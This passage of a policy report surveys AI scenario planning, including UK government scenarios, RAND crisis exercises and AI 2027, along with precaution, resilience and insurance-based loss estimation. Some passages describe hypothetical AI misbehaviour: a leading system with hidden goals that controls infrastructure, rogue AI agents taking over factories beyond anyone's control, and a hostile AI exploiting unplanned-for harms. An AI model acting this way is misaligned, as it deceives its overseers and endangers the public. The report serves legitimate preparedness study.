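The paper proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do in each scenario, at what threshold they would act, and what resources they would use. The registry's staff would look for gaps, such as a hospital plan that depends on a warning no company has promised to give. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public contracts or computing power, and those that failed to act when their own thresholds were reached could forfeit a bond.

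The registry would probably help even if only a few organisations took part, since two plans are enough to reveal a mismatch. Rival companies and states will not want to disclose their weaknesses, so some filings would have to stay confidential. The paper also concedes that organisations might file detailed plans they have neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out. It recommends regular reviews of the registry's design to catch such problems.

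## Scenarios and crisis exercises for advanced AI

A hospital can write a response plan only after someone has described the events it may face. For advanced AI, these descriptions are usually a set of scenarios, each a coherent account of one possible future. Planners test their plans against all of them without assuming that any one will come true. Herman Kahn developed the method at RAND in the 1950s to think about nuclear war. Shell's planners adopted it around 1970 and warned the company's managers about a sharp rise in oil prices before one occurred in 1973.

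A crisis exercise puts people inside one scenario and makes them decide what to do. Governments and AI companies now use both methods.

### How Britain built its scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers and officials, wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023, in time for the AI Safety Summit that November. It consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government. The resulting *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) starts from five factors that are important and hard to predict: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

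The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update published in June, explains how the team turned these five factors into scenarios. The team defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each factor in 2030, which gave 32 combinations. It then checked every outcome against every other and removed the inconsistent combinations, a procedure called morphological analysis. That left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

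The checking step can remove many futures quickly. Any two outcomes for different factors occur together in eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three factors can still go either way. If the team had decided that highly capable AI would never go largely unused, eight futures would have disappeared. If it had also decided that weak AI would never spread everywhere, these two opinions about adoption would have removed 16 futures, half the list, before anyone had written a story.

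The scenarios leave out anything the British government might do about AI, so that a department can add its own policy and see what difference it makes. In 2023, the office also left out every largely benign future, because most of its experts thought that a good outcome would need government action. It admitted that government inaction until 2030 is implausible. An official who reads the scenarios as forecasts will therefore be too pessimistic.

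### Five futures for 2030

The 2026 update separates job losses from adoption, bringing the number of factors to six, and scores each factor from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 5 represent the plausible extremes for 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means AI considerably better than the systems of mid-2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
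| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Progress slows after 2028 in the first two scenarios. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code but still needs people to step in occasionally, and most organisations give it little freedom to act. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download are nearly as capable as the best private ones. Small firms benefit, but so do criminals, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders.

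In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can do most of a remote office worker's job. The two differ mainly in what happens to workers. In Augmented Growth, laws, social attitudes and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and real wages rise. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate those jobs, only half of the displaced workers find new ones, and much of the profit leaves Britain. In the Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive work from 2029. The leading system developed hidden goals during training and controls critical infrastructure. An American public-private partnership decides who may use the best models.

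Suppose a health ministry plans to protect hospital networks with the best AI it can buy. The plan should work in Slow Burn and Augmented Growth, where defences keep up with most attacks. It looks weaker in Open Frontier, because attackers have nearly the same models. In Take-Off, Britain gets limited access to the best systems several months after the United States, and the public waits several months more. The ministry might then pay for something that doesn't depend on the newest model, such as the ability to run a ward on paper for a week.

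If a plan fails in Take-Off, though, the ministry cannot easily tell why. Take-Off is the only scenario with a capability score of 5, and it also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation, so the failure might come from the AI's ability, its hidden goals or the arms race. Modellers working on the Colorado River made the same complaint about ready-made storylines. Robust Decision Making avoids the problem by varying each factor separately.

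An annex compares the two editions. "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn because the office no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively. "AI Wild West" became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1 because it now represents a slowdown. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" became Transformation Economy, and its adoption score rose from 3 to 5 because firms cannot replace so many workers without using AI widely. The office combined "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" into Take-Off, and cut the safety score from 4 to 1. It also added a new scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities.

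The scale has changed since 2023, so these changes don't measure how the outlook has shifted. In 2023, a score of 3 described "moderately capable" systems, while a score of 1 now describes systems that outperform experts at software engineering. The annex also misstates Slow Burn's new access score as 2, while the scenario gives it as 3.

### Testing the range

The office describes the lowest plausible capability for 2030 as AI that supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". In mathematics, AI passed that level within six months of publication.

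On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three preprints a day later, following a sign error (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, Retraction Watch, October 2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. On 2 December, Anthropic posted its model Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. The answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) reports that an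 internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

In at least one field, AI in 2026 already exceeds Slow Burn, the office's minimum for 2030. The office named mathematics as a field where AI far outperforms experts, but only in its middle trajectory. A department whose work depends on mathematics, such as one responsible for encryption, should not treat Slow Burn as a realistic lower limit.

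The results are much weaker evidence about the rest of Slow Burn, which is mainly about open-ended work, learning after deployment, and adoption. Mathematics is an unusually favourable field for AI because a computer can check a proof, while a new drug still needs trials. People also chose the 4,000 problems, and the model made progress on about 9 per cent of them. METR's November tests suggest that judgement still lags. AI could prove great theorems in 2030 while most hospitals and law firms use it much as they do in Slow Burn. None of the five scenarios describes that combination, although it may be the closest to the situation at the end of 2026.

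The middle of the range may also be too low. In the trajectory that the office calls a continuation of current trends, AI in 2030 completes tasks that could take a person "a month or longer", and a month is about 170 working hours. METR's 50 per cent time horizon was about 12 hours in February 2026. It would reach 170 hours around June 2027 if it doubled every 129 days, or in spring 2028 at the older doubling time of seven months. METR's stricter 80 per cent horizon was about 3.1 hours in May 2026 and would reach 170 hours around May 2028 at the faster rate.

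The office warns that it did not simply extrapolate METR's data, which come mostly from well-defined software tasks. That is a fair defence, since a month of messy office work is harder than a month of well-defined programming. But for software, its "continued" trajectory may prove to be a slowdown.

### RAND's eight geopolitical futures

The British team removed combinations that seemed implausible. At RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) instead chose scenarios for their impact and accepted that some were unlikely. The scenarios in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* combine two questions: whether one developer leads or several race closely, and who gains power as a result.

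| Result | Several developers | One leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The researchers drafted the scenarios from published work, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, and revised them. They also borrowed from assumption-based planning by listing the assumptions each one depends on. For example, the coalition of democracies comes out ahead only if developers can keep AGI under control, the allies jointly keep advanced chips from their rivals, and being first brings an advantage. Pavel and colleagues doubt the last assumption, because a country that follows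 quickly might get most of the same benefits.

These lists are probably more useful than the stories, because an official who finds Cold War 2 far-fetched can still ask whether the allies' chip controls are holding. The main weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they interviewed mostly AI experts, so the scenarios may share those experts' blind spots. The two questions also affect each other, since a government that fears losing power may try to centralize development under its own control.

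*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios that range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. CFG started from 25 factors and chose the scenarios for variety as well as plausibility. A 2025 Canadian workshop, described in *AI National Security Scenarios*, concluded that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. That advice is hard to dispute, but governments would find it difficult to budget for such a wide range of possibilities.

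### Rehearsing the day after AGI

RAND also runs crisis exercises called "Day After AGI". In each one, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing senior members of the US National Security Council in a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players hear a briefing, discuss what to recommend to the president, and then learn that the crisis has changed, usually for the worse. RAND's analysts search the notes for the questions that divided the players, the abilities they wished the government had, and the plans they wished someone had written.

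The players need no preparation, so RAND can run the same crisis exercise with many groups. In an undated post, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios. The RAND centre that holds the exercises now reports hundreds of runs on its page, *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same crisis exercise. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which are spreading worldwide and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

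The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a coalition that included China. If the AI was acting alone, they needed China's help within days to shut down networks. The government could not do all of these at once, so players looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and better protecting critical infrastructure.

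Players also found that they didn't know how to switch off only the dangerous machines, or whether the government could do it at all. Some wanted to ask the public to destroy compromised robots, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. In every run, players wanted a private channel for discussing rogue AI with China to be set up before any crisis.

Some of these findings follow directly from the scenario, since people told that an unknown attacker has crippled the water supply will ask for better attribution and backup systems. The conflict between the responses to China and to rogue AI is more informative, because it gives a government a reason to improve attribution before it buys anything else. The dispute over robots is also useful, because officials could settle it now at little cost.

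The exercises are weaker evidence of how a real government would behave. Of the 50 players in the four runs, 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior, and one group of 12 included only one current or former official. RAND also had no comparison group, so the runs don't show that the abilities the players wanted would have helped. The researchers plan to repeat the crisis with some of those abilities available, which would be a better test. RAND's funders include several donors known for their concern about catastrophic risks from AI, though RAND says donors have no influence on its findings.

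In another crisis exercise, China announces a 200-billion-dollar programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and an American company then claims to have reached it already and asks Washington for support. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that over six runs the advice depended on whether players thought being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who did were more willing to take aggressive steps and bypass normal government procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with China. Two hours of discussion cannot settle whether being first would bring a lasting advantage, but the runs show that analysts should study this question first. Pavel and colleagues also left it open.

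*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants, in which a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against natural epidemics. The newest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), draws on 26 games about severe economic disruption.

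Leading AI companies have also been running Pentagon-style war games, according to *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026). If a company and a government rehearse the same disaster separately, each may assume that the other will act first.

### One detailed forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, presents a single scenario rather than a set of contrasting futures. It describes in detail, with dates and figures, how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence.

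Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in *AI 2027* that the story shows roughly their *mode*, the single most likely arrival date for AGI, and that their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. This explanation was originally in a footnote, and the writers later moved it to the foreword to make their views clearer. A mode and a median can differ by years. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 12 per cent in 2028, 10 in 2029, 8 in 2030 and 7 in 2031, with the rest later or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2031, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 per cent.

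A detailed forecast has the advantage that people can check it. Todd could compare its revenue figure for September 2026 with what Anthropic actually earned. Daniel Kokotajlo's similar 2021 story correctly anticipated chatbots, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing 100 million dollars. Nobody can score the British scenarios this way, because the office expects the real future to mix elements of all five.

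A plan built around one story may fail in every other, so *AI 2027* works best as an additional stress test for a department that wants to know what it would have to do month by month if progress were very fast.

### Strange futures and vivid ones

Critics of scenario planning object that screening for plausibility removes the futures planners most need to hear about. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who described this mistake in his 1962 foreword to a book on Pearl Harbor as "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". For example, US Army planners in the 1980s would probably have rejected a future without a Soviet threat as implausible.

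The Government Office for Science tries to compensate by asking departments to test their plans against shocks as well. However, one of its examples, unexpected global agreement on AI safety standards, is not far-fetched. RAND went further by choosing scenarios for their impact, but someone still has to think of them. An easy improvement would be for the team behind the 2023 exercise to publish the combinations it rejected, with reasons. It dropped 19 of 32 at the checking stage, and a reader in 2026 might find some of them worth reconsidering.

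Vivid detail causes the opposite problem by making a future seem more likely than it is. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked some professionals at a forecasting conference for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others for the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it is one way for the first to happen. Yet the average estimates were 0.14 per cent for the break alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and break.

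Readers are especially likely to overestimate the probability of a long scenario, because they tend to notice that each step is believable and forget to multiply the probabilities. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole scenario is about 11 per cent. Disasters may also be easier to picture than benefits. Members of the public who were shown the Government Office for Science's 2023 scenarios found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities.

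Defenders of the method reply that considering several contrasting scenarios makes people less likely to fixate on any one. Experiments support this only in part. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes two studies in which specialists on Canada and Japan worked through scenarios for those countries. Afterwards they rated so many outcomes as likely that their probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent. The flexible thinkers, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most affected. In *When Providing Optimistic and Pessimistic Scenarios Can Be Detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave people best-case and worst-case scenarios to help them forecast demand and plan production. The scenarios did not improve the decisions and sometimes made them worse.

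Other results are more favourable. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) had transport planners judge possible investments against several scenarios. The planners came to prefer more flexible investments, though their overall confidence did not change. In the fishery experiment by Gong, Lempert and colleagues, scenarios also steered people towards robust strategies.

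The studies suggest that scenarios help people design plans but make their probability estimates worse. A government can allow for this by having one group write and discuss the scenarios and another estimate their probabilities. The estimators should check that the probabilities add up to 100 per cent. None of these experiments concerned AI, and most measured effects within hours or days, so they don't show whether scenarios improve a ministry's decisions over several years.

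### Adding odds to scenarios

The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios, and says that estimating them was outside the project's scope. That makes it hard to set priorities. Suppose a budget will cover only one of two programmes. The first would prevent 50 billion pounds of harm in Take-Off and nothing elsewhere, while the second would prevent 10 billion in Slow Burn and 10 billion in Open Frontier. The second programme helps in two scenarios rather than one, but the first has the higher expected value if Take-Off is more than a fifth as likely as Slow Burn and Open Frontier combined.

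When scenarios come without probabilities, officials tend to supply their own. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for the health and care system and kept only the three with the more capable AI. It treated advanced AI as a given and asked how well the system could use it. That is a reasonable way to find out whether hospitals are ready for powerful AI, but it effectively gives no weight to the two scenarios in which AI advances slowly. If a health service had treated Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists as a given, it would have stopped training them and would now have too few.

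The office has a reasonable motive for leaving out probabilities, since readers might plan for the most likely scenario and ignore the rest. But it already judges likelihood when it calls a future plausible, and it states in its key findings that AI "will likely" operate more autonomously by 2030. Readers could challenge a rough probability range for each scenario more easily than an unstated threshold for plausibility, and the break-even calculation above requires only a ratio.

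Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with forecasting in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Planners would first write scenarios for the distant future. They would then ask what they would expect to see in the next year or two if the world were heading towards each one, and turn the answers into precise questions for skilled forecasters. The questions work like signposts, except that planners learn something from the forecasts before the events occur.

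The gap between downloadable and private models would make a good question. The office estimated the gap at about three months. It narrows in Open Frontier and grows to about 18 months in Transformation Economy. Suppose planners ask whether it will exceed six months at the end of 2027, and put the chance of a yes at 10 per cent if the world is heading for Open Frontier and 60 per cent if it is heading for Transformation Economy. By Bayes' rule, a yes multiplies the odds of Transformation Economy relative to Open Frontier by six, and a no divides them by 2.25. Officials who start from very different odds can use the same factors.

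They can also use the forecast before the answer is known. An official who considers only these two futures and thinks they are equally likely should raise the probability of Transformation Economy to 86 per cent if the answer is yes and lower it to 31 per cent if it is no. If good forecasters put the chance of a yes at 70 per cent, the official should already put the probability of Transformation Economy at about 69 per cent.

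The 10 and 60 per cent figures are still judgements, and no forecasting record can confirm them, because Open Frontier will not happen many times. A planner would want dozens of such questions, so that one bad judgement doesn't decide the result. But even many questions can share a flaw, for instance if they all measure the spending of a few American companies.

The most capable models could also look much the same in all three British scenarios through 2028, because progress slows only after 2028 in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and AI surpasses experts only from 2029 in Take-Off. Even an accurate forecast of METR's time horizon for 2027 would therefore hardly separate the scenarios. Useful questions would have to cover things that should diverge sooner, such as the gap between downloadable and private models, the share of AI research that AI does itself, and whether the United States and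 its allies are agreeing on safety standards.

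## Precaution and resilience against unforeseen harm

A ministry cannot write a scenario or choose a signpost for a harm that nobody has thought of, but it can still assess how vulnerable its own systems are. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read et al., 2014) gives the example of a coffee cup on a table. Millions of earthquakes a year at most make it wobble, but one strong earthquake would break it. Anyone can see that the cup is fragile and move it somewhere safer without knowing when that earthquake will come.

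In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals. A hospital that could work on paper for a few days did not need to have predicted the crash. The same ability would also help in a flood, a power cut or an attack by AI agents. Planners use the term *resilience* for the general capacity to limit harm, keep essential functions going and recover, whatever the cause of the shock.

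### The fourth quadrant

In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb sorts decisions by two properties. One is whether the events involved have thin or fat tails. The other is whether the result depends only on an event happening, as in a yes-or-no bet, or also on its size. The fourth quadrant combines fat tails with results that grow with the size of the event. An insurer that covers war damage falls in this quadrant because it pays more when the damage is greater. Taleb considers ordinary statistics dangerous in this quadrant and usable in the other three.

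He advises changing the exposure, since nobody can change the tail. If the insurer has sold 1,000 policies and caps each payout at $1 million, no war can cost it more than $1 billion. It still doesn't know how likely a war is, but its worst loss no longer depends on how large wars can get. A government has more trouble doing this, because any damage above the cap falls on its own citizens.

### Redundancy, barbells and antifragility

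*Redundancy* means keeping more capacity than normal conditions require. Taleb points to the human body, which has two kidneys although one is enough. With AI, redundancy can also mean using several suppliers. Suppose a country has 400 hospitals, and each AI supplier has a 2 per cent chance of a disabling failure each year. If one supplier serves them all, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that all 400 lose service. If four suppliers serve 100 hospitals each and fail independently, the chance that at least 100 lose service rises to nearly 8 per cent, but the chance that all 400 lose it in the same year falls to about one in six million.

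In both cases, an average of eight hospitals fail each year. The country is still much safer with four suppliers, because 300 working hospitals can take in patients from the other 100. Taleb and colleagues recommend spreading risk equally in this way, but warn that it works best when the sources of failure are unrelated. AI models trained on much the same text and running in the same data centres may well fail together.

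A *barbell strategy* combines great caution with a few small, extreme risks and avoids everything in between. In *The Black Swan*, Taleb describes an investor who keeps 85 to 90 per cent of their money in the safest assets available, such as Treasury bills, and puts the rest into very speculative bets. With a 90–10 split, the bets can cost at most 10 per cent of the total. A portfolio rated "medium risk" could lose far more if the rating is wrong.

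A benefits office could copy this by paying claims through an old, well-tested system and spending a tenth of its technology budget on ambitious AI experiments. It would have to keep the experiments strictly separate from the payment system, because an investor can lose only the money staked, while an experimental agent with access to the payments database can do damage far greater than its budget.

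Taleb coined *antifragile*, the title of his 2012 book, for things that gain from shocks instead of just withstanding them. Taleb and colleagues call something fragile if uncertainty harms it, which happens when harm grows faster than the shock. Suppose the harm from a power cut grows with the square of its length. A hospital certain of a five-hour cut expects 25 units of harm. One with an even chance of no cut or a ten-hour cut expects 50, half the 100 units that ten hours would do, although the average length is the same. If something is antifragile, its gains grow faster than the shock, so variation raises its average result.

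Taleb uses aviation as an example of a system that improves after failures. When a plane crashes, investigators publish the cause and manufacturers fix it, which makes later flights safer. Netflix causes small failures on purpose with a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down its servers at random during working hours, when staff are there to see what breaks. A hospital could similarly switch off a non-critical AI tool for an hour each month without warning. Failures improve a system only if they are small enough to survive and someone investigates them. Airlines have had to report accidents for decades, while rules on reporting AI incidents are new and cover few companies.

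### The argument from ruin

Some shocks are so destructive that nothing is left to learn from them. A gambler who loses everything cannot keep betting, and an extinct species does not come back. Taleb and colleagues call this *ruin* and argue that a society should not accept even a small chance of it.

Small chances of ruin accumulate. If the chance of ruin is *p* every year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. At one in 10,000 a year, the chance of survival falls to about 37 per cent after 10,000 years. However small *p* is, the chance of survival eventually approaches zero. People may miss this because each gamble looks reasonable by itself, and surviving one seems to justify the next.

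The other reason is that a permanent loss is infinite, so any probability of it above zero outweighs every finite benefit. Taleb and colleagues therefore reject cost-benefit analysis for these cases and place the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action. They add that scientific doubt strengthens the case for caution, because someone who distrusts climate models, for example, should consider a wider range of outcomes possible, including ruinous ones.

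The argument about accumulation depends on how the risk changes over time. If the yearly risks are p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the chance of survival is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

If ruin is never certain in any one year, the chance of avoiding it forever shrinks to zero only if the yearly risks add up to infinity. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the risks add up to just 2 per cent, so that chance stays above zero.

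| Yearly risk, starting at 1% | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 37% | 0% |
| Falls to 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 95% | 0% |
| Halves every ten years | 86% | 86% |
| Halves every year | 98% | 98% |

In the second row, ruin is certain in the long run, but the chance of survival would take roughly 10^30 years to fall to one half, so no government needs to plan for it. With AI, much therefore depends on whether the danger is temporary or permanent. The yearly risk could fall quickly if engineers learn to control advanced AI, but it may not fall at all if each new generation of models brings new risks.

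The argument from infinite loss would justify spending any sum to prevent any conceivable route to extinction, which is the objection Nordhaus raised against Weitzman. Taleb and colleagues answer that some risks are practically zero, since life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. That record is a good reason not to worry much about ordinary natural hazards, but it doesn't show that the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered viruses is small, because these have existed for less than a century.

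### When every option carries a risk

The *precautionary principle* has weak and strong versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak one, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few people object to this version. Strong versions forbid an action until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objected that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction, because each carries some risk. For example, a country that closes its nuclear plants as a precaution may burn more coal. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2019) estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mainly through air pollution. A ban on AI in drug research would prevent some accidents but leave some patients without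 a treatment. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people apply it to the dangers they notice and overlook the others.

Taleb and colleagues partly agree. They call an unlimited precautionary principle naive and confine theirs to harm that is both irreversible and systemic, meaning it can spread through the whole system. They apply it to genetically modified crops, because these can crossbreed with wild plants and spread beyond recall, but not to small-scale nuclear power, because accidents stay fairly local and engineers have studied them at length.

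Classifying genetically engineered crops as a risk of ruin is much harder to defend. In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that foods from these crops were less safe than others. Taleb and colleagues can reply that evidence of ruin would appear only once the ruin had happened. But if no amount of safe use counts as evidence, it is hard to see how supporters of any new crop could meet the burden of proof.

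Limiting the principle answers Sunstein's objection where inaction carries no risk of ruin, which is probably the case for most technologies. AI may be an exception, because it might also prevent other catastrophes. If engineered pandemics and nuclear war carry a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of ruin, the chance of surviving a century is about 82 per cent. If advanced AI adds a one-time 5 per cent chance of ruin but then halves the yearly risk, the chance of survival rises to 86 per cent. On these assumptions, AI improves the odds as long as the one-time risk is below about 9.5 per cent.

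These numbers are invented, and AI could just as well raise the yearly risk. But if both options can end in ruin, both have an infinite expected loss, so the planner can't use the principle to choose between them and has to go back to comparing probabilities.

### Resilience proposals for AI

Proposals to make societies resilient to AI differ mainly in the harm they prepare for. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to cause problems like those of earlier technologies, and they make resilience their general approach to catastrophic risk. They treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. A government that followed their advice would fund research on AI's risks, collect reports of incidents, protect whistleblowers and strengthen defences outside the models, such as email filters that catch phishing whether a person or an AI wrote it. It would avoid restricting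 powerful models to a few companies, because that could create single points of failure.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would do great harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But measures that assume AI is normal could also do great harm if it is not. They give that possibility little weight because they reject the idea of a very fast takeoff.

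*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), a guide supported by the Montreal AI research institute Mila, advises governments to reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread and keep the capacity to adapt as knowledge improves. It adds that governments that wait for conclusive data may get it too late to prevent harm. For a health ministry, this could mean replacing outdated software, separating hospital networks from one another and signing short contracts with AI suppliers. The three aims are hard to dispute, but a finance ministry would still have to decide how much to spend on each.

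Brian Jackson of RAND is more specific. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that in complex systems with tightly linked parts, small failures combine in ways no designer foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. Jackson expects AI agents to cause such accidents regularly, even if developers try hard to prevent them, and proposes measures at several levels:

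- individuals keep some money in an account that their AI agent cannot reach;
- firms limit how many orders an agent can place in an hour;
- infrastructure operators keep a way to run without AI, and data centres learn to shut off one customer's system without closing the whole site;
- state and local governments check in advance whether they have the legal power to disconnect a data centre;
- the national government coordinates all this, shares warnings, clarifies liability and insurance, and helps displaced workers.

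Jackson presents resilience as a competitive advantage. In one example, a country that gets advanced AI later, but loses 5 per cent less to accidents, eventually overtakes the leader. This happens quickly only if accidents are very costly. If AI brings each country 100 a year in benefits and accidents cost the leader 95, the leader nets 5 a year. A rival that starts five years later, with accident costs of 90.25, nets 9.75 a year and catches up about ten years after the leader started. If the leader's accidents cost only 10, catching up takes about 900 years. Resilience measures may still be worth their cost in that case, but they would not be a practical way to win a race.

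If leaders believe that the first country with AGI will gain a lasting advantage, a country that is falling behind may be tempted to attack. During the Cold War, submarines that could survive a first nuclear strike made such a strike less attractive. RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it. These two measures could work against each other, because a rival may see a system that neutralises its weapons as preparation for an attack.

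### Pricing disasters that have not happened

A government deciding how much to spend on precaution and resilience needs some idea of the possible damage. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying a yearly exercise from the American terrorism insurance programme. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers estimate what it would cost them. One scenario specified the Atlanta street corner where a car bomb would scatter radioactive caesium, and the wind speed. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware attacks a large cloud provider.

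All but the smallest insurers in this market have to take part, and at least 90 per cent respond. The programme costs between 4 and 7 million dollars a year. In one modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than 240 billion dollars. Carpenter and colleagues want the government to do the same for AI disasters.

Insurers using this version estimate only the loss if the event happens, so they don't need the probabilities that deep uncertainty rules out. A planner can use that estimate to find a break-even point. If an AI disaster would cost 240 billion dollars and a programme costing 1 billion a year would halve the damage, the programme pays for itself when the yearly chance of the disaster is above 1 in 120. However, the estimate has to represent a whole class of similar events, since nobody expects the exact event that was modelled. If losses within the class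 have a fat tail, planners can learn little about the other events from one example.

The theory behind the proposal does ask for probabilities. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that "God alone knows". Writing scenarios moves events from the last group into the second, and underwriters then estimate how often each would occur and how much it would cost. In the model, an analyst who does not do this notices only a fraction π of each imagined risk. The analyst then underestimates its yearly cost by

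(1 − π) × λ × ξ

where λ is the number of events per year and ξ the average loss. For a disaster that costs 100 billion dollars and happens once a century, an analyst with π of 0.2 is 800 million a year too low.

The formula requires a value for λ, which planners lack under deep uncertainty. The model also assumes that the average loss is finite. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove the deepest uncertainty, but argue that it makes reasoning about it more disciplined. Underwriters judge the likelihood of scenarios that other people wrote, so they can call a frightening one far-fetched. Carpenter and colleagues also suggest keeping some scenarios secret, because a hostile AI system might otherwise choose exactly the harms that nobody had written down.

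Underwriters may not be much better than anyone else at estimating λ for AI. According to EconoFact, insurers often doubt that they can cover large AI losses, partly because they have no reliable data for predicting them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG and WR Berkley are among the insurers that have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Underwriters' loss estimates deserve more trust than their estimates of λ, because a hospital closed by an AI attack loses about as much as one closed by a storm.

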